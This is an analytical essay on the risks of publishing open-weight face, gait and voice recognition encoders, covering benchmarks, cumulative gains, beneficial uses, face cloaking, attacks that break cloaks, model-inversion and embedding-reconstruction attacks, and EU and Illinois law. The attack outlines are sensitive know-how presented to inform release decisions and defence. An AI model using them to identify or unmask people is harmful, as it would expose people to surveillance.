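Another ordinary face encoder that is slightly better on passport-style photographs adds little to what a stalker, a shopkeeper or a police force can do. Free packages already recognise clear portraits well, and nobody can recall them. Someone with a small labelled collection could also adapt a general vision model. Progress on this kind of image is slowing too. According to the survey, the gains from more training data begin to level off at about 42 million images or two million people.

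The argument is much weaker for a model that is the first free one to work under difficult conditions. On TinyFace, a collection of faces averaging 20 by 16 pixels, the best published encoder in the survey put the right person first in 75.8% of searches. On IJB-S, in which surveillance video of 202 people is matched against good photographs, the best figure was 73.0%. The survey also ran a harder version of that test, with fewer gallery photographs per person, and added strangers to the gallery:

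| People in the gallery | Right person ranked first | Enrolled person found, with false alarms in 1% of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 43.7% |
| 5,202 | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 38.0% |

With about 10,000 people in the gallery, such a system would miss more than six in ten of the people its operator was looking for. If a developer has an encoder that finds nine in ten, free software that fails most of the time is not an alternative to it, however many copies are in circulation. The results of Hom and colleagues show that vendors sell better systems for video, but a vendor can refuse to sell to a customer.

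The gap is just as wide for gait, because published encoders still often fail when people change clothes or the camera is unfamiliar. A free model that handled both changes would give every owner of a camera network a capability they can't download today.

How much one more release adds can change quickly. The first free encoder that could reliably recognize masked faces gave its users a new capability. InsightFace's own figures suggest that its free pack now misses fewer than one in ten hard faces, so the next such encoder adds less. Other disguises still work against most free models. *SapiensID* (2025) points out that face encoders perform poorly when software cannot align the face, and proposes a single model for any picture of a person, whether or not the face is visible. Releasing the weights of such a model would weaken the protection a protester gets from covering her face completely.

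Before relying on the argument that the technology is already available, a developer can test it by comparing the new model with the best free encoder. Both should get the same preprocessing and run under the conditions that the misuser it is concerned about would face, with strangers in the gallery. If the new model succeeds where the free one mostly fails, releasing it would give that misuser a capability that isn't yet freely available.

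### Does published vision research reach surveillance systems?

Some researchers doubt that a publication affects surveillance, since companies could develop what they need themselves. Two large studies have traced links between computer vision research and surveillance, and their main figures seem to contradict each other.

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and over 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as surveillance-related if it contained certain indicator words. Among papers cited by patents, half of those from the 1990s were cited by at least one surveillance patent, compared with 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the two decades.

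The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 of the patents citing them. Of these, 90 papers and 86 patents extracted data about people, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reported on the version of the study that Nature published in 2025.

*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found a much smaller share. It used software to identify the research tasks in about 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, dealt with visual surveillance, and the share was under 10% in every region.

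Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. Acharya and colleagues looked for six tasks: recognising faces, following a person from camera to camera, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. They left out vehicle tracking. They also left out general-purpose work such as removing noise from images, because it is used on wedding photographs as well as surveillance footage. Kalluri and colleagues counted any paper that extracted data about people or about places where people live and work, including homes, offices and roads. A paper on labelling the furniture in an office would count in the second study but not the first.

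The teams also drew on different collections of papers. Kalluri's team read only patent-cited papers from one prestigious conference, while CSET counted the whole English-language field, including thousands of papers that no inventor cited. This difference matters even under a narrow definition. Of the 100 papers that Kalluri's team read, 35 used data about body parts, most often faces, which is still more than six times CSET's share.

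Neither figure measures marginal risk. A patent citation shows that an inventor or examiner knew of a paper, not that the invention depended on it, and many patents never become products. CSET's count covers what researchers set out to study, not who used their results. In an example from Acharya and colleagues, the most cited 2019 paper on tracking people between cameras got most of its improvement from general methods of training neural networks. So general vision research may help surveillance more than the 5.5% suggests, though nobody can trace much of that help to a particular paper.

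In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined 469 technology companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found documented military or surveillance ties for 44%, and about 30% of the sponsors with ties did not disclose them publicly. A large company counts even if surveillance is a small part of its business, so the figure is weak evidence of how any one sponsor uses the research. Still, the ties make it hard to argue that surveillance firms pay no attention to the field.

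The disagreement over definitions matters little for a developer of recognition models, because recognising faces and following people between cameras count as surveillance in both studies. It matters more for someone publishing an object detector, which may end up in a camera system without anyone having planned it.

### How small improvements add up

A developer who follows the marginal-risk method usually compares a new model with the latest free one. If every developer does this, a series of small, reasonable-looking releases can add up to a large change.

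Suppose a search system misses 20% of the enrolled people it looks for. Five developers then publish encoders one after another, and each removes a tenth of the errors that remain:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

After five releases, the miss rate has fallen from 20% to 11.8%, so about 59% of the original errors remain. The first developer lowered it from 20% to 18% and the fifth from 13.1% to 11.8%. Each developer could truthfully report a minor improvement. Two more releases with the same proportional reduction would leave fewer than half of the original errors.

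Published face encoders have improved in much the same way. The table orders them by accuracy rather than date, using the survey's figures for IJB-C at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

| Encoder | Training images | Genuine matches rejected | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 5.8 million | 2.91% | – |
| AdaFace | 4.2 million | 2.61% | 10% |
| AdaFace | 12 million | 2.34% | 10% |
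| KP-RPE | 12 million | 2.18% | 7% |
| UniTSFace | 42 million | 2.01% | 8% |

Each step removed at most about a tenth of the errors, but together they removed 31%. Some of the improvement came from new training sets rather than new methods, so someone who publishes a large set of labelled faces also contributes.

If the other four developers released their models anyway, holding back the fifth would have prevented only a small part of the change. But all five followed the same rule, which was to publish whenever the added risk looked small, and that rule produced the whole 41% reduction. A conference, a model-hosting site or a company with a series of releases sets rules that cover many models, so it should consider their total effect.

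The method of Kapoor and colleagues allows more than one baseline, so developers can compare a model with the best free one available today and with the best free one available at a fixed earlier date, such as five years ago. The second comparison shows how far the series of releases has advanced the technology.

Harm does not change in proportion to error rates, however. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 11.8% makes little difference to a man looking for one woman, whom he probably would have found anyway. But a shop chain with 10,000 false alerts a year may find the system too much trouble to run, and five successive 10% cuts in its false match rate would reduce them to about 5,900. At some point during that decline, the chain may decide to install cameras in every branch, and a release that brings only a small improvement can prompt that decision.

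### Bringing a harm forward or making it permanent

A developer may accept that its model adds a new capability but expect a competitor to publish something similar soon. In that case the release brings the harm forward rather than causing all of it. This argument is weaker the less sure the developer is that the competitor will publish.

Let H be the harm in each year that such a model is freely available, and count harm over 20 years. If a competitor would have published an equivalent in two years, releasing now adds two years of harm, or 2H. If nobody else ever would have, it adds 20H, ten times as much. Now let q be the chance that no equivalent would otherwise have appeared within the 20 years, either because nobody else could build one or because a law or shared norm stopped them. The expected added harm is

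2H + q × 18H

| Chance that nobody else would have released an equivalent (q) | Expected added harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2H |
| 10% | 3.8H |
| 25% | 6.5H |
| 50% | 11H |
| 100% | 20H |

A developer who is 90% sure that the competitor will release its model, and who counts only the harm from the two years before then, leaves out almost half of the expected harm. Once q exceeds one in nine, the possibility of permanent harm adds more to the expected total than the two years do.

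Equivalents of an ordinary face encoder are already public, so the delay and q are both zero. A long-range model is different because few groups have the distant-camera footage needed to train one. Predictions about competitors can also be too pessimistic. Six years, rather than two, passed between Google's disclosure that it had held back a face search tool and the founding of Clearview.

A constant H is too simple for a harm that becomes entrenched, growing as operators add people to their galleries and agencies come to rely on the results. Suppose the harm is one unit in the first year, two in the second, and so on up to 20. It totals 210 units over 20 years if it starts now, and 171 over the same period if it starts two years later. The early release therefore adds 39 units, or about 19% of the total, compared with 10% when the harm is constant. Those 39 units equal the harm of the two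 worst years, because the early release puts the harm two years further along in every later year.

Benefits can be estimated the same way. If a model helps blind people recognise their friends, releasing it two years earlier gives them two more years of that help, and releasing a model that nobody else would publish may give them 20. By this estimate, waiting is better only when the lasting harm is larger than the lasting benefit, or when developers can deliver most of the benefit without giving the weights to everyone.

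## What openness gives, and whether it needs the weights

People use open recognition models to sort family photographs, help blind people recognise their friends, check systems for bias, test disguises and identify officials. These uses are a reason to release new weights only if people could not do the same things another way. The developer could run the model as a hosted service, give the weights only to approved applicants, or leave people to use an older free model.

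### Photo albums on the owner's machine

PhotoPrism and Immich are photo programs that people install on their own computers or home servers instead of storing their pictures with a company. Both encode every face as an embedding and group the embeddings that lie close together, and the owner names each group. According to Immich's *Facial Recognition*, the program by default creates an entry for a new person only when it has at least three similar faces, so most strangers in the background of holiday pictures never get one.

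People who use a hosted recognition service have to send it their pictures, which they could avoid by running an open-weight model themselves. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Everalbum, the company behind the photo-storage app Ever, had misled customers about its use of face recognition. Everalbum had used faces from their photographs to develop recognition software that it sold to businesses. It agreed in the settlement to delete the models.

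Face-grouping software can keep photo albums private only if the weights are on the owner's machine, but those weights do not have to be open. Apple's Photos app, for example, groups faces on the phone with Apple's own model. This helps only Apple's customers, and it protects the weights imperfectly. In 2021 a programmer extracted another Apple network, the image-matching model NeuralHash, from the company's phone software. A gated release does not suit free photo software either, because the software's makers would have to vet every household.

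An older model is good enough for most albums. New PhotoPrism libraries use SFace, a compact encoder that produces 128 numbers per face. PhotoPrism's *Face Recognition* rates a model about eight times as large in the same quality band, so the developers ship the smaller one. Mistakes also do little harm. If the software compares each of an album's 20,000 faces with 50 named people at a false match rate of one in 10,000, it will make about 100 false matches, which the owner can correct by hand.

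Some developers use stronger encoders anyway. *FaceCluster*, by Filonenko, Makarov and Savchenko, describes a photo organiser that runs entirely on the user's machine. It uses an improved version of KP-RPE, the open encoder that beat a commercial system in Geradts's test on photographs. A better encoder may save the user some corrections on small or turned faces, but it helps someone searching surveillance footage far more.

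Immich also shows how little a restrictive licence limits access. It uses InsightFace's released models, and according to the README for its machine-learning component, InsightFace gave permission by email in March 2023. That permission does not cover redistribution or commercial use by others, yet Immich's copy of the weights is on a public model-hosting site.

### Naming people for those who cannot recognise them

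Blind people and people with prosopagnosia, who see faces but cannot tell whose they are, have the best personal reason to want face recognition. Estimates of the share of people with prosopagnosia range from about 1% to 3%. Someone with either condition mostly needs a small gallery of family, friends and colleagues, who can agree to be in it.

Companies already sell or give away face recognition tools for blind people without publishing the weights. Microsoft's free phone app Seeing AI lets a blind user save pictures of people they know, and says their names when they are in front of the camera. OrCam's MyEye, a small camera that clips to glasses, does the same without an internet connection but costs thousands of dollars.

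Users of a hosted tool depend on the company's decisions. Facebook used to name people in its picture descriptions for blind users. When Meta deleted its face templates in 2021, it acknowledged that these descriptions would lose the names, which had appeared in about 4% of photographs. In 2023 Kashmir Hill reported on Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand who had used an app with an OpenAI model to describe pictures of people. The app then began withholding descriptions of faces for privacy reasons. Mosen thought he should have a right to the information that a sighted person gets by looking.

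A free encoder protects users from decisions like these, and an old one can handle a gallery of 200 friends photographed in good light. Live images are harder because a camera on someone's glasses sees people who are moving, turned away or badly lit, so a better encoder would help more here than in a photo album. But the same encoder could also recognise strangers in those conditions.

Developers can deliver most of this benefit by licensing a strong encoder to makers of accessibility apps, which would run it on the device and let users enrol the people they know. Licensing leaves out volunteers who want to build a tool for a relative. It also depends on the app maker staying in business, which is a good reason to keep older free encoders available.

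### Bias audits

The best-known audits used commercial services that anyone could pay for. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which guessed each person's gender. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year and found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for that group.

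Those audits tested gender classification, which is a different task from identifying a person. The American Civil Liberties Union tested identification in 2018. It used Amazon's service to search for all 535 members of the US Congress in a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs. The test cost $12.33 and produced 28 false matches. People of colour made up about 40% of those falsely matched but 20% of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold, which was looser than the one Amazon recommended to police.

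NIST's 2019 demographic study covered far more systems. Developers sent NIST compiled software, and NIST ran it on its own photographs without publishing the weights. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the usual gap between East Asian and white faces.

All three projects needed only a system's scores or decisions, not its weights. But access to a service can end. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft limited its face service to approved customers. In 2024 comments to a US government agency about general-purpose models, Hugging Face, which runs the largest model-sharing site, argued that hosted access makes research less reliable. A host can force a version change or alter inputs and outputs without telling the researcher. Hugging Face has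 a commercial interest in open weights, but the problem is real for anyone trying to repeat a test a year later.

Weights let researchers examine how an encoder represents a group and run it unchanged for years. They are less useful for finding the cause of a bias, which usually requires training several models on different data. Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) did this and found that training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a racially balanced set. Their experiment depended on labelled images and training code.

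Auditors can examine a newly released model, but doing so teaches them little about the encoders that Clearview or a border agency uses. Public pressure on those operators to submit to testing, as vendors do with NIST, would target the systems that can lead to an arrest. A developer who wants outsiders to check a new encoder before others build products on it need only give auditors gated access.

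### Disguising faces and voices

Face-cloaking tools make small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it, so that a search engine that copies the picture stores a misleading embedding. The person making the cloak rarely has the search engine's encoder, so they use a public one instead. This works because encoders trained on similar data for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

*Fawkes* (2020), a tool from the University of Chicago, picks a photograph t of a different person and looks for a change δ to the user's photograph x that makes

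‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖

as small as possible, while keeping the change too slight for people to notice. Here f is the stand-in encoder. The altered picture still looks like the user, but its embedding moves towards the other person's. If a search engine builds its gallery from such pictures, an ordinary photograph from a street camera will land far from the user's entries and match someone else or nobody. In the developers' tests, Fawkes succeeded every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

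To find δ, the software has to calculate how each pixel affects the embedding, which requires the encoder's weights. *LowKey* (2021) uses several encoders at once so that the cloak does not depend on the quirks of one. It reports that the cloak cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%, but warns that it does not always protect users and that disguises strong enough to fool the best systems may have to be visible.

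Voice anonymisation also relies on public encoders. One common method separates a recording into words, pitch and a speaker embedding, replaces the embedding with that of an invented speaker, and resynthesises the speech. Researchers then test whether a speaker encoder can still link the result to the original voice. An equal error rate of 50% would mean the encoder did no better than chance.

The results of these tests depend heavily on what the attacker knows. An encoder trained on ordinary speech often does badly on anonymised recordings, but it improves after retraining on speech from the same anonymisation tool. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), Tomashenko and colleagues invited teams to break seven anonymisation systems. The best attacks had equal error rates 25% to 44% lower than the organisers' own attack, which already used retraining. A whistleblower's anonymised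 recording could therefore withstand a weaker attack but not a stronger one.

### A test of twelve disguises

Wei and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tests de-identification, the altering of a face so that software no longer recognises the person but the picture stays useful for other purposes. They ran 12 methods on 99,928 images of 2,069 people, then tried to match the altered faces to the originals with three public encoders, ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace. They counted a method as successful on an image if the encoders no longer made the match at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

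| Methods | Faces successfully disguised |
|---|---|
| TI-DIM, TIP-IM, CIAGAN | 93–96% |
| Chameleon, G²Face, DiffAM, AMT-GAN, WeakenDiff, MI-FGSM, PGD | At most 27%, and under 1% for three of them |
| Adv-Makeup, DeID-rPPG | None |

CIAGAN succeeds by replacing the face, so it loses the expression and the positions of the features. TI-DIM and TIP-IM add small changes designed to work on encoders other than the ones used to make them. DiffAM adds digital make-up designed to fool FaceNet and three other encoders. Wei and colleagues found that it worked poorly on the newer encoders, and concluded that earlier studies often reported good privacy because they had tested against a single, outdated encoder.

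That is evidence that defenders, though not necessarily everyone, need access to current encoders. Testing a finished disguise takes only a similarity score, which a hosted service can provide. At an illustrative price of a tenth of a US cent per comparison, scoring all 1.2 million altered pictures against their originals would cost about $1,200. Designing a disguise requires the weights, but this is mostly done by research groups that a gated release could serve. LowKey ran as a website, so users did not need their own encoder, but they had to upload their photographs.

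### Cloaked photographs and later models

A cloak, a change made to a photo to fool face recognition, has to work against encoders that do not yet exist. Radiya-Dixit and Hong (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two cloaking tools, Fawkes and LowKey. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. The paper points out that users alter a photo once, before posting it, and cannot change the copy that a search engine has taken, so the engine's operator can try each new encoder on it.

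An operator can therefore wait for better encoders without knowing anything about cloaking, but one who knows about it can act sooner because the tools are public. The operator cloaks a collection of labelled photographs, trains an encoder to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings, and uses that encoder on the scraped pictures. Radiya-Dixit and Hong also showed that an operator with access to the tool can detect cloaked pictures, which could draw attention to the people trying to hide.

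A simple calculation shows how quickly protection can wear away. Suppose a cloak has a 90% chance of fooling each new encoder, and that the chances are independent. The chance that it fools ten in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The true figure may be higher, because real encoders resemble one another and a cloak that fools one is more likely to fool another. But the operator needs only one encoder that the cloak doesn't fool.

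Switching encoders takes little effort. PhotoPrism has a command that re-encodes every face in a library with a newer model and keeps the names the owner has already assigned, which makes upgrading convenient for a family. A search company that has kept its scraped photographs can also re-encode them, including a gallery full of cloaked photographs.

Releasing a new encoder helps people cloak only the photographs they have not yet posted. It can also expose every photograph they cloaked earlier, and one usable photograph linked to a name is enough to add someone to a recognition gallery. A developer therefore cannot justify publishing a stronger encoder mainly by saying that it will help people hide. Withholding it would not protect previously cloaked photographs from Clearview, which trains its own models, but might preserve some protection against people who rely on free software.

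Researchers should still test cloaks against the newest encoders and publish the results, because users who trust a broken cloak may post pictures they would otherwise keep private. Researchers can do this without publishing the encoders. For someone at serious risk, not posting the photograph is safer than relying on a cloak.

### Power for citizens and for states

Supporters of open release argue that governments and a few companies will have face recognition anyway, so keeping models closed only denies it to everyone else. The best evidence is Clearview, which in the US sells only to government bodies. With free encoders, activists can identify officials without a company's approval.

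A better encoder is more useful to whoever has the larger gallery. Suppose a new release cuts the share of enrolled people that a search misses from 20% to 10%. An activist with 9,000 official portraits could recognise up to 900 more people. An agency with photographs of 100 million residents could recognise up to 10 million more. The agency also has cameras that supply images to search with, and it can detain the people it identifies.

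This comparison assumes that both sides would use the free encoder. A rich country's police already buy systems that outperform free ones, so another release may not help them and may narrow the gap slightly. A government that has cameras and identity photographs but no good supplier would gain much more. Hugging Face argues that states do not need open weights because they would rather build their own models, which is plausible for a major power but not for a small police force with few engineers.

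Activists can also do a lot with older models, which handle small galleries of official portraits well. A better encoder would help activists most when officials wear masks or the only footage is blurred. It would also help agencies search for masked protesters, and agencies have far more footage to search.

Hosted services sometimes give the public this power too. Bellingcat, a group that uses public sources to investigate war crimes and spies, has used Microsoft's face comparison service to check whether two photographs show the same person. If Microsoft withdrew the service, an investigator could still compare two clear portraits with a free encoder. The argument about power is therefore a good reason to keep today's free encoders available, but a much weaker reason to publish the first free model that works on masked or distant faces.

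### Impact statements in research papers

Researchers usually say they publish weights so that others can check and build on their work. FunFace, an encoder for low-quality images, benefited from this. Its developers found no published results on the drone and surveillance benchmarks for the encoders they wanted to compare it with, so they downloaded those encoders and ran the tests themselves. Gated access would have allowed the same comparison, but with more delay and the risk that another developer never answered the request.

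Babnik and colleagues concede that their work could strengthen surveillance, and add in their ethical statement that they do not endorse uses that violate the law or human rights. They trained some of their models on data derived from MS-Celeb-1M, the withdrawn collection of celebrity photographs, to compare their results with earlier work, and they promised not to redistribute the images. But if the models they release include the ones trained on those images, recipients will still get the recognition ability that the images made possible.

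Boutros, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *CR-FIQA*, built a model that estimates how useful a photograph will be for face recognition. They wrote that they "acknowledge, however reject" malicious use, and planned to publish the model under a licence that bars commercial use. The model can also recognise faces. When they tested its larger version as a face encoder, it accepted 96.23% of same-person pairs on IJB-C at a false match rate of one in 10,000, almost the same as ArcFace's 96.28%. A developer publishing a tool for a related task should check whether it can recognise people too.

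Conference rules have not led researchers to say much more. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks them to describe safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, such as usage guidelines or restricted access. In *CemiFace*, Sun, Patras and colleagues (2024) generated artificial faces for training encoders, partly to reduce privacy concerns. Asked about safeguards, they answered that they had avoided data banned from use in face recognition and had discussed privacy. They also admitted that the encoder their method relies on was trained on photographs of people who had not consented.

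Avoiding banned or withdrawn images protects the people in the training data, but not those a finished encoder will identify, who are usually different people. Sun and colleagues' artificial faces have the same limit, because an encoder trained entirely on invented people can still recognise real ones.

A more useful statement would describe what the release lets someone do that they could not do before, and Babnik and colleagues already had the figures to write one. Their encoder accepted 16.2% of same-person pairs from surveillance cameras, while AdaFace trained on the same images accepted 10.4%. Both would miss most of the people an operator was looking for, but the new encoder would find about 50% more of them.

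## What the law asks of a developer before release

Privacy and AI laws rarely require a developer to assess what strangers could do with a new encoder. They mostly regulate the photographs and recordings used for training, and the search systems that people later build with the weights. The checks below are in the order a developer meets them, from collecting the data to publishing the files.

### Training data in the European Union

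The GDPR applies as soon as a developer in the EU collects photographs, recordings or walking footage of identifiable people. The developer needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. To rely on a legitimate interest, the developer must show that the interest is lawful and real, that pursuing it requires the data, and that the rights of those people do not outweigh it.

Article 9 is stricter and bans processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or data that the person has clearly made public. A photograph alone is not biometric data in this sense, but an embedding computed to recognise the person is. Developers could argue that training identifies nobody, because the network only learns to tell labelled strangers apart.

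The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, left this argument open. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves Article 9 outside its scope but cites rulings by the EU's highest court. The court has ruled that if a collection mixes sensitive and ordinary data that nobody can separate at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole collection under the ban. It has also ruled that people make their data public in the required sense only if they intended to, through a clear affirmative act.

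A company in Lyon that trains a speaker encoder on YouTube interviews can't rely on the clips being public. It would need the speakers' explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for scientific research under EU or national law. The rule may loosen, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for AI development. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement on the package containing it in the first half of 2027.

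Since July 2026, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act has allowed developers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct harmful bias if no other data would do. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass it to anyone else, so they cannot publish the test set with the weights.

### Training data in Illinois

Before a private organisation obtains a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires it to explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a written release. The organisation may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. The Act does not list gait or photographs among the data it covers, but judges have let people sue companies that measured the faces in photographs.

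People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since August 2024, a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects their data in the same way. A training set that includes 1,000 Illinois residents could still cost its owner between $1 million and $5 million.

The main test of how BIPA applies to face datasets concerned IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset. In 2014 Yahoo released about 100 million photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr, the photo site it then owned. IBM's researchers took a million of them and measured the faces in ten ways, including the distances between features, skin colour and predicted age, so that others could check how diverse their own datasets were. According to *Vance v Microsoft* (2022), a decision of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, IBM gave the dataset free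 to researchers who filled in a questionnaire and promised to use it only for non-commercial research and not to identify anyone in it.

Illinois residents Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk sued Microsoft and other companies because IBM's face dataset included at least 61 of Vance's photographs and 24 of Janecyk's. Two people working for Microsoft had downloaded it in February 2019: an intern studying how people use face recognition, and a contractor designing a benchmark for face recognition software that Microsoft was thinking of acquiring. IBM's questionnaire therefore did not keep out someone with a commercial project. Both soon decided that the pictures did not suit their work. Microsoft could not establish where the contractor's copy had been stored.

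Microsoft won in October 2022, and Amazon and Google won later. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that too little of the companies' conduct had taken place in Illinois. The judge in the Microsoft case thought that even an encrypted copy on an Illinois server would have been too weak a connection to the state. Microsoft and Amazon also defeated a claim that they had profited unjustly, because their staff had not used the facial measurements or trained on the dataset. The cases against IBM and FaceFirst, a face recognition company, ended by agreement, so no court decided whether IBM had broken the law by distributing the measurements.

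A developer who trains an encoder on such a set could not use the second defence, and one whose staff work in Illinois would struggle to use the first. Anyone who publishes face measurements or embeddings with the weights is in the same position as IBM and has no ruling to rely on.

### When weights count as personal data

Training can also leave information about people in the weights. If someone could use that information to learn about an identifiable person, the weights are personal data, and publishing them needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. The EDPB has said that a trained model is not always anonymous. Some models contain personal data by design, such as a voice generator tuned on one person's recordings to imitate them. Face encoders are different, because developers build them to recognise people who were not in the training data.

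A model of this second kind counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training set from its weights and the chance of obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant. Regulators consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

Open release makes both tests harder to pass. Only employees have access to an internal model, but an unknown number of people can attack published weights using unknown methods. Output filters may stop someone who queries the model but not someone who has the weights. The EDPB expects developers to keep records of their testing against known attacks, but warns that passing is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer failed in its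 duty to demonstrate compliance.

The answer also matters to companies that download the model. If the weights contain personal data, a company using them in the EU should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. A shop chain considering an encoder trained on MS-Celeb-1M, the withdrawn celebrity collection, would have to take that history into account. If the weights are anonymous, unlawful training does not make their later use unlawful, but the GDPR still applies to every probe image and every face in the chain's gallery.

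### How attackers recover faces from models and embeddings

The mildest attack, membership inference, tests whether a person was in the training data by looking for signs that the model handles their pictures differently. ArcFace, for example, identifies people it was trained on slightly more often than other people. That gap is too small to reveal whether a particular person was in the training data, but stronger attacks look for the same kind of difference.

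Model inversion reconstructs a person's face from a recognition model. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart did this to small models trained on 40 people. Their attack picks one person from the model's list and starts with a blank image. It then calculates which pixel changes would make the model more confident that the image shows that person, makes them, and repeats until a face appears. The most skilled workers shown a reconstruction could pick the right person from a line-up up to 95% of the time.

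This attack uses the final layer, which assigns images to the people in the training data. Deng and colleagues discarded that layer after training, which removes the easiest target. A developer who mistakenly publishes a complete training checkpoint also publishes a reference direction for each person in the training data, which works much like a stored embedding of that person. Developers can check their files for this layer in minutes.

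Discarding the layer does not protect embeddings that someone has already stored. An attacker who has an encoder f and a stolen embedding e can search for an image x that makes

‖f(x) − e‖

as small as possible. In a later version of the ArcFace paper, Deng and colleagues did much the same with their own trained network. It produced recognisable faces of people inside and outside the training data, without a separate image generator.

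A trained generator can quickly rebuild faces from many embeddings. Guangcan Mai, Kai Cao, Pong Yuen and Anil Jain built one in 2018 and tested it on the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, 95.2% of the rebuilt faces matched the photograph the embedding came from, and 58.1% matched a different photograph of the same person.

An operator who deletes the photographs but keeps the embeddings therefore still holds face data, because others can partly reconstruct the faces from them. Publishing an encoder makes any gallery built with it more sensitive, because someone who steals the gallery can then use the encoder to attempt that reconstruction. A company that has used an encoder privately for years should consider the risk to its customers' stored embeddings before it releases the weights.

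### What the EU AI Act bans

Two bans in the AI Act directly affect face search, and both took effect in February 2025. Article 5(1)(e), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans supplying or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of face pictures from the internet or security camera footage.

A company that copied Clearview's method in Europe would break the EU AI Act's ban on scraping faces to build recognition databases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban covers steps taken before recognition. Publishing an encoder does not break the rule, because an encoder does not scrape images, but publishing it with an AI crawler that harvests profile pictures could. It is less clear whether a labelled training set counts as a face recognition database, since anyone with an encoder could search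 one. The ban covers only faces, so a developer who scrapes voices has to consider the GDPR instead.

Article 5(1)(h) restricts law enforcement's use of live remote identification in public places. Some lawmakers wanted a complete ban, but Biometric Update reported in December 2023 that negotiators had agreed to allow it under conditions. Police may use it to look for missing people, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The rule binds only the user, so the publisher of a free encoder would not break the law if police ran it on live crowd footage without approval.

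### The high-risk class

The Act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry duties. One is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. The text in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes verification, so a phone's face unlock does not count. The class covers more than street cameras. The European Commission gives the example of software that finds public figures in broadcasters' archives by face or voice.

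The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the instructions and monitor how it works. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect must also request approval within 48 hours.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act in effect since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

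Encoder weights alone fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. As Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out, the Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models. A model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, and a face encoder is not general-purpose because it does one narrow task. A vision-language model that can name people in photographs is general-purpose, and the EU has separate rules and a code of practice for general-purpose models.

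Packaging can change how the Act treats a model. If a company publishes its encoder with a face detector, a gallery tool and a web page for searching camera footage, and advertises the bundle for finding people in crowds, it has supplied a high-risk system and is the provider. This is true even if the download is free, because the Act covers free products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

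### How far the open-source exemption reaches

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes the exceptions, which include high-risk systems and banned practices. An open licence would therefore not exempt the company with the crowd-search bundle. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, calls the exemption very limited in scope.

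Open licences help developers more when they release components, including models. A firm that supplies a component for a high-risk system normally has to sign an agreement to provide information and technical help. Article 25(4), as amended, exempts anyone who publicly releases components other than general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence. Someone who posts an encoder under the MIT licence therefore does not have to give that help to a border agency's contractor.

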